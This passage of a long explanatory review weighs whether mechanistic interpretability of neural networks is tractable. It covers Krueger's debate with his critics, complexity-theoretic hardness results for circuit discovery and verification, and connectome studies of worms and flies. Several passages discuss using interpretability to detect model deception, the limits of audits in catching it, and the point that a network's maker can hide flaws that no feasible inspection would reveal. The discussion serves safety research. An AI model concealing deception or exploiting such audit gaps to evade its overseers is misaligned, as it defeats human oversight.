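3. Recognising the principles in a trained network and extracting them is no easier than deliberately building with them.
4. If there are no such principles, mechanistic interpretability should not be expected to yield safe and competitive systems either.

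Krueger concluded that if strong tractability is true, mechanistic interpretability is probably not the best way to engineer competitive AGI-level systems. The step from interpretable systems to simple principles depends largely on what "interpretable" means. The other premises are empirical: they concern what people already know, how much work each route takes and how much safety a partial understanding provides. Krueger supported them with an analogy and a rhetorical question. He called the argument "handwavy" and spent about an hour writing it up. He also allowed that interpretability makes sense as part of a portfolio, for instance as an extra way to detect danger that catches some problems and misses many, and he did not claim that Russell's approach was clearly better.

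Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, compared a deep network to a program by an amateur who knows nothing about the subject and has tweaked the code until it passes every test. Such a program may be very hard to interpret and may fail spectacularly on inputs that the tests left out. According to Holtman, people who work on provably safe software long ago gave up trying to prove the safety of existing tangled code that passes its tests. They build the program from the ground up so that a proof is possible. He finds reverse engineering intellectually interesting but thinks it has very limited potential for making high-risk components safe.

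The comparison works for testing, but programmers who throw away tangled code usually know how to write a clean replacement. Krueger's critics dispute whether AI researchers know how to do the same for neural networks.

### Does anyone know how to build the car?

The best-known reply to Krueger in the discussion under the post came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who disputed the premise that people already know some of the principles. He replaced the broken car in the analogy with two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises, and then with the car from *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car as long as nobody sees the legs running underneath. He argued that people don't know the mechanics, thermodynamics or chemistry needed for an engine, and that they study the elephant mainly to learn them.

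Another commenter, LawrenceC, said that nobody knew how to build a system by hand that could do many of the things GPT-3 could do. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and current models do far more, so a hand-built system would now have to do much more to match them. LawrenceC conceded to Krueger's side that researchers had not yet extracted from a large network any algorithm that would have been harder to write by hand.

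Krueger answered that if the principles really are unknown, interpretability becomes harder too, since we would have to use its tools to discover them. He also doubted that most people worked on interpretability for that purpose. As he understood it, they usually wanted to find out whether a model was doing something bad, such as deceiving people, and then withhold it, build the next one differently or train the behaviour away. Both points are fair, but people can learn a new principle by studying a working example, so Wentworth's reply does give a reason to start with the elephant.

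Wentworth had a further objection that applies even if the principles are known. His post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks very easy to interpret, in large part because its labels are English words. If someone replaced "rain" and "wet" with X2 and X4, the diagram would still show what depends on what, but a reader would no longer know what it was about.

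In a system that combines neural networks with symbols, a network has to connect the word "wet" to wet sidewalks. If it has learned to respond to shiny surfaces instead, the rest of the system will reason correctly, but about shiny surfaces. Wentworth argued that developers can't just train a network to output the right symbols and assume that the symbols mean what the developers intended. Dividing the system into modules doesn't help much if nobody knows what the signals between them mean. He favoured putting readable logic on top of neural networks, but thought that interpretability was a necessary step towards it.

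Krueger replied that symbols could be correctly connected to the world without anyone having verified it, and that confidence in the connections might also come from experiments or a principled theory of how to train them. He thought the choice between engineering and reverse engineering arises again in deciding how to make these connections. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which approach is easier. Wentworth's objection shows that Russell's kind of system would contain some trained parts, but not that studying those parts is easier than building the rest of the system.

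### Readable parts that nobody could have assembled

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, questioned the premise that extracting the principles is no easier than building with them. He found Krueger's argument somewhat plausible if "interpretable" means that researchers understand a system well enough to rebuild it from scratch, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever reach that standard. He proposed a lower standard, in which an AGI-level system consists of pieces that correspond to understandable concepts, and researchers can find the pieces responsible for any behaviour and follow how they combine. Nanda thought that even this standard would probably not be met, but that meeting it would be a huge gain for alignment.

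By this standard, a system can be readable without resting on a few simple principles. Anyone can follow the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin once researchers have found it. But a designer would have to think of every such association, decide how strong each one should be and make them all work together. Nanda expected a lot of subtlety in which pieces form and how they connect, and thought that training with a lot of computing power would handle this far more easily than human engineers could.

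This is probably the strongest reply to Krueger, because it accepts that trained networks may be interpretable and still explains why people could not have built them directly. Krueger responded that understanding comes in degrees, and that researchers can work towards any degree of it either by extracting pieces from a trained network or by assembling them. He thought it was not at all clear that extraction was easier. He considered an argument from complexity theory that recognising a circuit is easier than constructing it, but noted that researchers still have to find the circuits in a trained network.

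The two sides disagreed about which task is harder, and neither had measured the difficulty. An argument from the number of pieces can also apply to both tasks. If there are too many for designers to assemble, there may be too many for investigators to read, unless the investigators need only a few of them.

### How much is partial understanding worth?

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at the research organisation Redwood Research, disputed Krueger's premise that interpretability won't help without simple principles. He thought partial understanding might be enough. Researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying, he argued, without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was", so Krueger's case applies only to comprehensive reverse engineering. Krueger accused him of moving the goalposts. He called it almost trivially true that partial understanding gives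 some evidence, but doubted that it gives much. He thought researchers probably would need to understand the choice between "is" and "was" to determine whether a model was lying.

Krueger's scepticism stems partly from his belief that weak tractability is probably false, which he suggested might contribute more than the analogy does. He thought intelligence might involve concepts with no crisp core, and gave "fairness" as a possible example. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, comparing AI models to other complex systems in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections.

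In *Take 1*, Charlie Steiner (2022) considers how those weak connections would affect an audit, and criticizes any safety plan that relies on people turning a network into fine-grained pseudocode, a plain-language version of a program. One such plan, microscope AI, is to train a system, work out how it does its job, and then do the job ourselves. A less demanding plan is to read through the system's processes and check that none of them is doing anything bad.

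Steiner's example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers can work out how some of its neurons detect curves. It is harder to show that the other neurons do not, so researchers typically rely on experiments, such as disabling those other neurons and testing whether the network still recognises rainbows. To explain how the network tells dogs from cats, they might work from curve detectors to nose shapes, and from spike detectors to fur texture. Steiner expects the resulting diagram to look plausible but fail in use. If researchers used it to try to swap the network's perception of dogs and cats, the intervention would be brittle, and some information would get through by routes the diagram left out.

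Steiner's reason is that "neural networks leak". A few large flows of information account for much of a network's behaviour, and layers of ever smaller perturbations add a little more. Researchers study the strong connections because they have the best chance of interpreting those. An audit could therefore find some bad behaviour, especially if it was large and obvious, but could not guarantee that no other bad behaviour remained. Steiner thinks that analysts' diagrams of neural networks contain too little machinery, which is nearly the reverse of Braitenberg's warning that analysts imagine too much.

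Beren, a commenter, objected that perhaps 20% of the circuits do 80% of the work. He thought deception requires large-scale coordination across the network, so researchers would have a good chance of catching it among the main circuits. Steiner agreed about the 80% if "work" means reducing the loss in predicting text, but he thought a lot of important cognition goes into the last 0.01 bits of that reduction.

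A change that matters a great deal on rare occasions can look negligible on average. Suppose a change inside the model makes the correct word about a thousand times more probable at one place in every thousand and has no effect elsewhere. The gain is about 10 bits at that place, but an average of about 0.01 bits per word. Deception might look like this, or it might need the large-scale coordination that Beren expects. This is an empirical question, and neither of them offered evidence on it.

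Steiner wanted developers to have good abstract arguments about a system's alignment before they start training it, but he did not conclude that they should build AI from understood parts. The arguments would also cover whether tests on toy problems would be informative, and developers could then use interpretability to check the details on which the arguments depend. Nanda, who had defended interpretability against Krueger, particularly praised this suggestion. It requires less from interpretability than a full audit would, but somebody has to come up with the arguments.

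Participants in these discussions disagreed about how well reverse engineering was going. LawrenceC thought networks had turned out to be surprisingly interpretable, and pointed to a circuit that Redwood had found in a 125-million-weight version of GPT-2. Another commenter, habryka, thought understanding had barely kept up with changes in architecture, and Krueger was unconvinced by the GPT-2 result. Three years later, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) still reported significant criticism of the field's tractability and the soundness of its methods.

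### Whether the two routes meet the same obstacle

In a short follow-up, Krueger wrote that deep learning gives people advanced systems they don't understand well, which better reverse engineering would help them understand, while Russell's approach gives them less advanced systems that they do understand, which better engineering would improve. His intuition was that both routes face the same underlying difficulty, although he admitted that this picture seemed to suggest otherwise. For the ambitious goal of explaining a whole system, he thought the main obstacle was people's limited ability to comprehend such a complex explanation, and he saw no reason why reverse engineering should overcome this more easily than engineering.

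If he is right, human comprehension limits both routes. Designers who insist on understanding every part may have to stop before their system is competitive, while developers who train a network get a competitive system first and may never understand it. Without Krueger's condition about competitiveness, designing from understood parts would clearly be easier, since anybody can build a simple system that they understand.

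One obstacle affects both understanding a trained network and designing an aligned one. Krueger noted that an advanced system will probably use resources outside itself, much as people write things down to extend their memory, so understanding the system alone will not be enough. The behaviour of Braitenberg's vehicles also depends on their surroundings. Dawson and colleagues could make a robot's behaviour much more complicated by changing only the lights around it.

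A reply to the follow-up pointed out that large designed systems also surprise their makers. A large codebase may contain bugs and unintended interactions even if engineers have commented and labelled every part, and before deploying a powerful system of this kind, someone would still have to explain how the whole thing works on various test cases. Krueger found the idea of a general reverse-engineering skill vague, but he agreed that any system needs testing. Designers do start with a record of what each part is for, which investigators of a trained network lack. When a designed system misbehaves, its designers can compare what a part does with what they meant it to do.

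## What complexity theory says about finding, building and checking

In computational complexity theory, a task's difficulty is measured by how fast the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem. This is one way to measure the difficulty that Krueger and his critics argued about. The idea that recognising a circuit should be easier than constructing one also comes from complexity theory.

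### Finding an answer and recognising one

Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. The class NP contains problems like this one, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains polynomial time as a number of steps that grows no faster than n^k, where n is the size of the problem and k is a constant. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also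 in NP. Finding a clique, a group of a given size whose members are all friends, is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

If checking is easier than finding, people who study a trained network seem to have an advantage, because training has already found a mechanism that works and they only have to recognise it. But easier checking can also favour designers, who could generate many candidate designs and keep the ones that pass inspection. Both arguments assume that people can reliably recognise a good explanation or a good design.

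That is true of cliques, because the definition is exact, and of mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the unique games conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), writes in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. So a check can be completely reliable without giving anyone much understanding.

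Explanations of neural networks usually lack such a check. Many explanations fitted the tiny XOR networks, and sufficiently flexible maps made even untrained language models seem to follow an algorithm. "Aligned" has no definition that a computer could test a design against. Quick checks, such as comparing outputs on a few thousand inputs, accept some bad candidates. A stricter criterion may be hard to check even when it is exact. For example, confirming that a circuit behaves like the whole network on every possible input requires showing that no input makes the two differ.

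### Searching a network for a circuit

Many researchers expect neural networks to be easier to reverse engineer than brains because every part of a network can be observed and changed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, call this expectation folklore and test it on the problem of deciding, given a network, an input and a number u, whether a circuit of at most u neurons can produce the network's output on its own.

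They proved that this is NP-hard by translating the clique problem into it. For any set of people, they construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons that does the job if and only if some k of the people are all friends with one another. For 300 friends, the circuit would have 45,152 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits in every network could therefore be used to find cliques quickly too. Seeing every weight doesn't help, because the clique problem is hard even with a complete list of who is friends with whom.

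*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to most of the things researchers look for in a network. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of language models. The table gives its main results.

| What the researcher looks for | On known inputs | On every possible input |
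|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: at most u neurons that change the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: at most k neurons whose activations, copied from a run on another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
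| Necessary circuit: at most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons: at least k neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit: a sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Polynomial time | Open |
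| Quasi-minimal patching: the same relaxation applied to patching | Polynomial time | Open |

For coNP problems, a "no" answer is easy to confirm, here by pointing to a removal that changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ problems have the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, ...". Theorists believe these are harder than NP-complete problems, because even checking a proposed answer can be intractable. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set are often unfaithful elsewhere.

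Accepting a slightly worse answer doesn't make the first five searches in the table tractable. Unless standard conjectures are false, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest, or get as close to the smallest size as the user likes in exchange for more computing time. Standard conjectures also rule out randomised methods that are nearly always right or nearly always fast. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either. Even counting the sufficient circuits in a network is intractable, so researchers can't easily tell whether a rough search is likely to find one.

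The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Each head is either in a circuit or not, so there are 2^144, or about 2.2 × 10^43, possible subsets. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 7 × 10^26 years. Only 487,344 subsets have exactly three heads, so a search for very small circuits is feasible. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Navigation software finds the shortest route through a road network in moments, even though the number of possible routes is enormous. The hardness proofs show that, if P ≠ NP, no comparably fast method works for every neural network.

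Researchers can instead try removing components one at a time, leaving out those that barely affect the output. One pass through GPT-2's attention heads takes 144 tests. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method of this kind is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary parts, but is unlikely to find the smallest circuits.

The difference appears even in the XOR network trained by gradient descent. Removing neuron A reverses the network's output for 00, so the whole network, with A marked as indispensable, is a valid quasi-minimal answer. But removing B as well brings the output back down to 0.02. Someone who stopped at the quasi-minimal answer would not know that the network needs neither hidden neuron to get this input right.

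Some relaxations give up less of the original problem than others. For example, a researcher can check whether an output on a known input survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a chosen set of 20 by testing all of the roughly one million subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

### The unproved assumptions, and what changed in 2026

These hardness results depend on two conjectures, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. The second matters for the claim that shallow networks don't help. It implies that for some problems, including clique, the exponential part of the running time cannot depend only on one small quantity, such as the size of the clique. AI systems settled several related questions in 2026, but apparently neither of these conjectures.

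The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), refuted the hypothesis with computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removed one reason to believe that conjecture. But as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, mentions the new algorithm and still uses W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is intractable.

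The refutation also has no practical effect on anyone searching for circuits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in any computer's memory.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Many experts had regarded proving it as a step towards proving P ≠ NP, which remains open. Fortnow does not expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", but Aaronson wrote that he now felt one was not far off, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

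### Training is hard in the worst case too

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three neurons is NP-complete. Their network has the same shape as the small XOR networks, except that each neuron is either on or off and the number of inputs can grow. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives the right output for every training example.

Finding a small sufficient circuit for a known input is also NP-complete, and any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other in polynomial time, so by this measure the two tasks are equally hard. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would make both easy, so we might not learn which is easier even if we knew whether P = NP.

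Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of weights. One reason is that they use many more than three neurons. With about as many hidden neurons as training examples, it is easy to write down weights that fit every example. Another reason is that nobody chose the training data to make the problem hard. Fortnow says P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks work well on the problems people care about, but adds that we have no real idea why they are so powerful.

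Circuit discovery could turn out the same way. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour. But judging training by the methods of 1988 would have underestimated how well it could work. The failures of current circuit discovery methods likewise show that the methods are weak, but don't quite show that the problem is hard for the networks people actually train.

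The success of training is also less relevant to alignment than it looks. Gradient descent is very good at improving a numerical score computed at every step, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a system is aligned in untested situations.

### Checking a finished network

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs 7", rather than how it is written. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem is sometimes cited as proof that nobody can verify an AI system.

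The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fixed, finite network. Its proof relies on programs that may run forever, whereas a network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of limited size. Someone could in principle test every input, but there are far too many to try. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10^4814 inputs of full length. The theorem becomes relevant again if a network can use unlimited external memory and run without a time limit.

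Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Designers need just one program that does what they want, and they can choose one they know how to prove things about. This is an advantage of designing from understood parts, and developers who train for behaviour mostly give it up because they have to take whatever mechanism gradient descent finds.

A more relevant result for finite networks concerns ReLU neurons, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Once we know which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations. It is easy to confirm a single bad input, but proving that there are none may require dealing with every combination. Katz and colleagues still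 verified several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, and so up to 2 × 10^90 combinations, because their method could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

So verification is possible in principle and sometimes manageable, but in the worst case it takes a lot of computation. These results assume that someone can write down the forbidden output, which is easy for a steering command and much harder for deception. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a network can even hide flaws in it that no feasible inspection would reveal.

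### Whether a short explanation has to exist

All of these searches would be pointless if some networks worked for no reason that anyone could state briefly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks this doesn't happen. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits (not parts of neural networks) in which every gate can be run backwards.

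Take a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an "advice string" π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

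With n = 10, 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10^−445. So if a circuit has property P, it seems there must be a reason. For a circuit that flips every bit, the reason is obvious, because an input ending in zeros always produces an output ending in ones. The conjecture says, in effect, that there is always a reason and that it is short enough to write down and check.

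V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random circuits, so the advice string need not be a proof. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

ARC cares about this because a trained network also has a surprising property, a far lower loss than a random network. ARC writes that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. If the conjecture is true, human investigators would still lack a fast way to find explanations, because it only guarantees that V can check them. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. It wants to use them in automated tasks such as estimating the probability of very rare failures.

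The conjecture still appears to be open. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes moving the question from logic circuits to neural networks. It shows that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero, which makes such networks a promising baseline for what counts as a coincidence.

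In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. The conjecture behind this goal, as *Low probability estimation* summarises it, is that an algorithm which exploits a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as running the network on random inputs. Researchers can test this conjecture on one kind of network at a time, without first settling whether every coincidence has an explanation.

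## What complete wiring diagrams of brains have and have not explained

Since 1986, neuroscientists have had a nearly complete connectome, or map of neurons and the synapses between them, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and they now have several for the fruit fly. *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), argues that nobody could reverse engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, and that neuroscientists long tried to do much the same with brains. The worm and the fly give some idea of how much the diagram helps.

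### How to make a connectome, and what it leaves out

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched it around the clock for 12 days so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph most of the slices.

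The next step is segmentation. In a single slice, a nerve fibre is a small outline among many, and software has to work out which outline in the next slice belongs to the same cell. Neural networks do most of this and also detect the synapses. If they join two outlines wrongly, they may attach a whole branch to the wrong neuron, so people proofread the result. The mouse dataset has more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, and people have proofread only a subset of the neurons. Researchers made the first worm map without such software, by tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images, and the work took about a decade.

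A finished connectome gives the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. This count is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers usually infer which from the chemical the neuron releases, but some chemicals, such as glutamate in flies, can do either, depending on the receptor. Maps of chemical synapses also tend to leave out gap junctions, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. They omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons respond. They also can't show plasticity, the way connections change as an animal learns, because the tissue comes from one animal at one moment.

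The two small XOR networks work differently, but their wiring diagrams are identical if the strengths and signs of the connections are omitted.

### The worm after forty years

The worm has 302 neurons, and a widely used version of its map contains 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. The original map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), earlier researchers filled the gap by assuming, without justification, that a few neurons were representative of others.

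*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved. Structural features predict quite a lot about the circuits for crawling. But when a worm switches between roaming and staying put, its neurons coordinate differently even though the wiring is the same. Which neurons excite others and which inhibit them is also partly guesswork. Modellers commonly assume that 26 neurons are inhibitory and the rest excitatory, because electrophysiological evidence is still lacking.

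Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of the map in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms so that they could activate single neurons with light and watch the others through a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) met a strict statistical criterion for a functional connection, whether direct or through other neurons.

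Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment from the anatomy. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts and the signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about how the neurons behave over time. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs, the simulation's R² was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections, improved the score, but it remained poor.

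One reason is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, and based on the anatomy, three types of neuron should not have responded to it. All three responded strongly. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with a defect in releasing certain chemicals outside synapses. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, some in less than a second.

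The atlas has its own weaknesses. The worms were immobilised during the recordings, and the engineered strain crawls at most a fifth of normal speed. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong, which would make the anatomy look less informative than it is. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection consistently showed no response. The worm is still weaker evidence than it seems that complete information fails to produce understanding, because its map was nearly complete for synapses but lacked some of the routes that signals take and much of what determines their effect.

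Modellers can also check their work against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), for example, compares simulated responses for a core group of neurons with the measured ones.

### A fly brain with one free number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates the fly brain, which is much larger than the worm's, using 127,400 neurons that all follow the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Firing affects each downstream neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the chemical that the firing neuron releases is used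 to predict whether the effect raises or lowers the voltage. The researchers had only one number to choose, the size of the effect per synapse.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

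Next they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would not activate MN9, 4 also made flies extend it. The model was right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 87%, because few types have this effect. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this screen.

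The more impressive successes are predictions that nobody would have made by looking at the map. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts. In a circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

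The model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. All the model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one has no effect unless another input is driving it. The model also missed the role of Usnea, which may act through signalling chemicals that the model omits. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever such signalling is extensive, as in the worm.

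### Fixed wiring and trained settings

Another way to deal with missing numbers is to train them. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of the fly's optic lobe, which processes what the eye sees. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and with how many synapses. The neurons belong to 64 types, and the model gave all neurons of a type the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. Gradient descent adjusted these until the network could detect motion in videos. Training used no recordings of neural activity.

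They trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with results from 26 experimental studies. For all 32 types of neuron whose preference was known, the networks' median response correctly showed whether the neuron responds more to brightening or to dimming. The networks also reproduced the fly's best-known motion detectors, T4 and T5, each of which has four subtypes that prefer different directions. Untrained networks with the right wiring but random settings still predicted the light preferences well, but predicted the direction preferences poorly. Trained networks also did poorly when they had only the connections between types of neuron, without the detailed wiring.

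The map and the task together did not determine the mechanism. One subtype, T4c, prefers upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in some of the 50 networks, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The upward and downward groups differed in whether two of T4c's input neurons responded to light or to dark. The two groups' average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, less than half a per cent apart. By experimenting on one of the two input neurons, researchers would learn which group to discard and how the other neurons behave.

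Training can also hide a model's errors. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They sent signals from the fly's legs to randomly chosen sensory neurons in the worm, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so this reveals nothing about either animal. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

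Lappalainen and colleagues also added a trained network to read out the motion, but they guarded against this problem by giving it only the activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing one instant with another, so the modelled neurons had to make that comparison. They also checked the model against recordings from real neurons, a test the sphinx could not have passed.

### Wiring as a source of hypotheses

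Researchers used a connectome of the fly's nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to a spinal cord, to choose what to test. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the neurons that produce the rhythm of walking by simulating 4,604 neurons. Nobody had measured these neurons' individual properties, so the researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated the simulation many times. In the simulation, they switched on each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain to see which made the leg motor neurons oscillate. Only 37 produced clear oscillations.

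Of the two types that stood out, DNg100 was already known to make flies walk, but nobody had studied what DNb08 does. When Pugliese and colleagues activated DNb08 with light in headless flies, the front and middle legs moved rhythmically, as predicted, but the flies did not walk. Their movements looked more like the searching motions insects make when their legs aren't touching the ground.

To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers removed simulated neurons one at a time and kept each removal that left the rhythm intact. For DNg100, 62% of 1,024 such searches ended with the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second. The second excites the third, which inhibits the other two after a short delay. The third neuron then loses its input and falls silent, and the cycle repeats. For DNb08, the most common result was a five-neuron circuit that included the first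 two of these three.

The experiment confirmed what DNb08 does, but not that these neurons generate the rhythm. Testing that will require new genetic tools to target them. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that a second team, which started from the connections of neurons known to control walking, arrived at a different, five-neuron circuit. It shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit and two with the circuit for DNb08. It may also explain how the left and right legs alternate, which the simulation did not reproduce.

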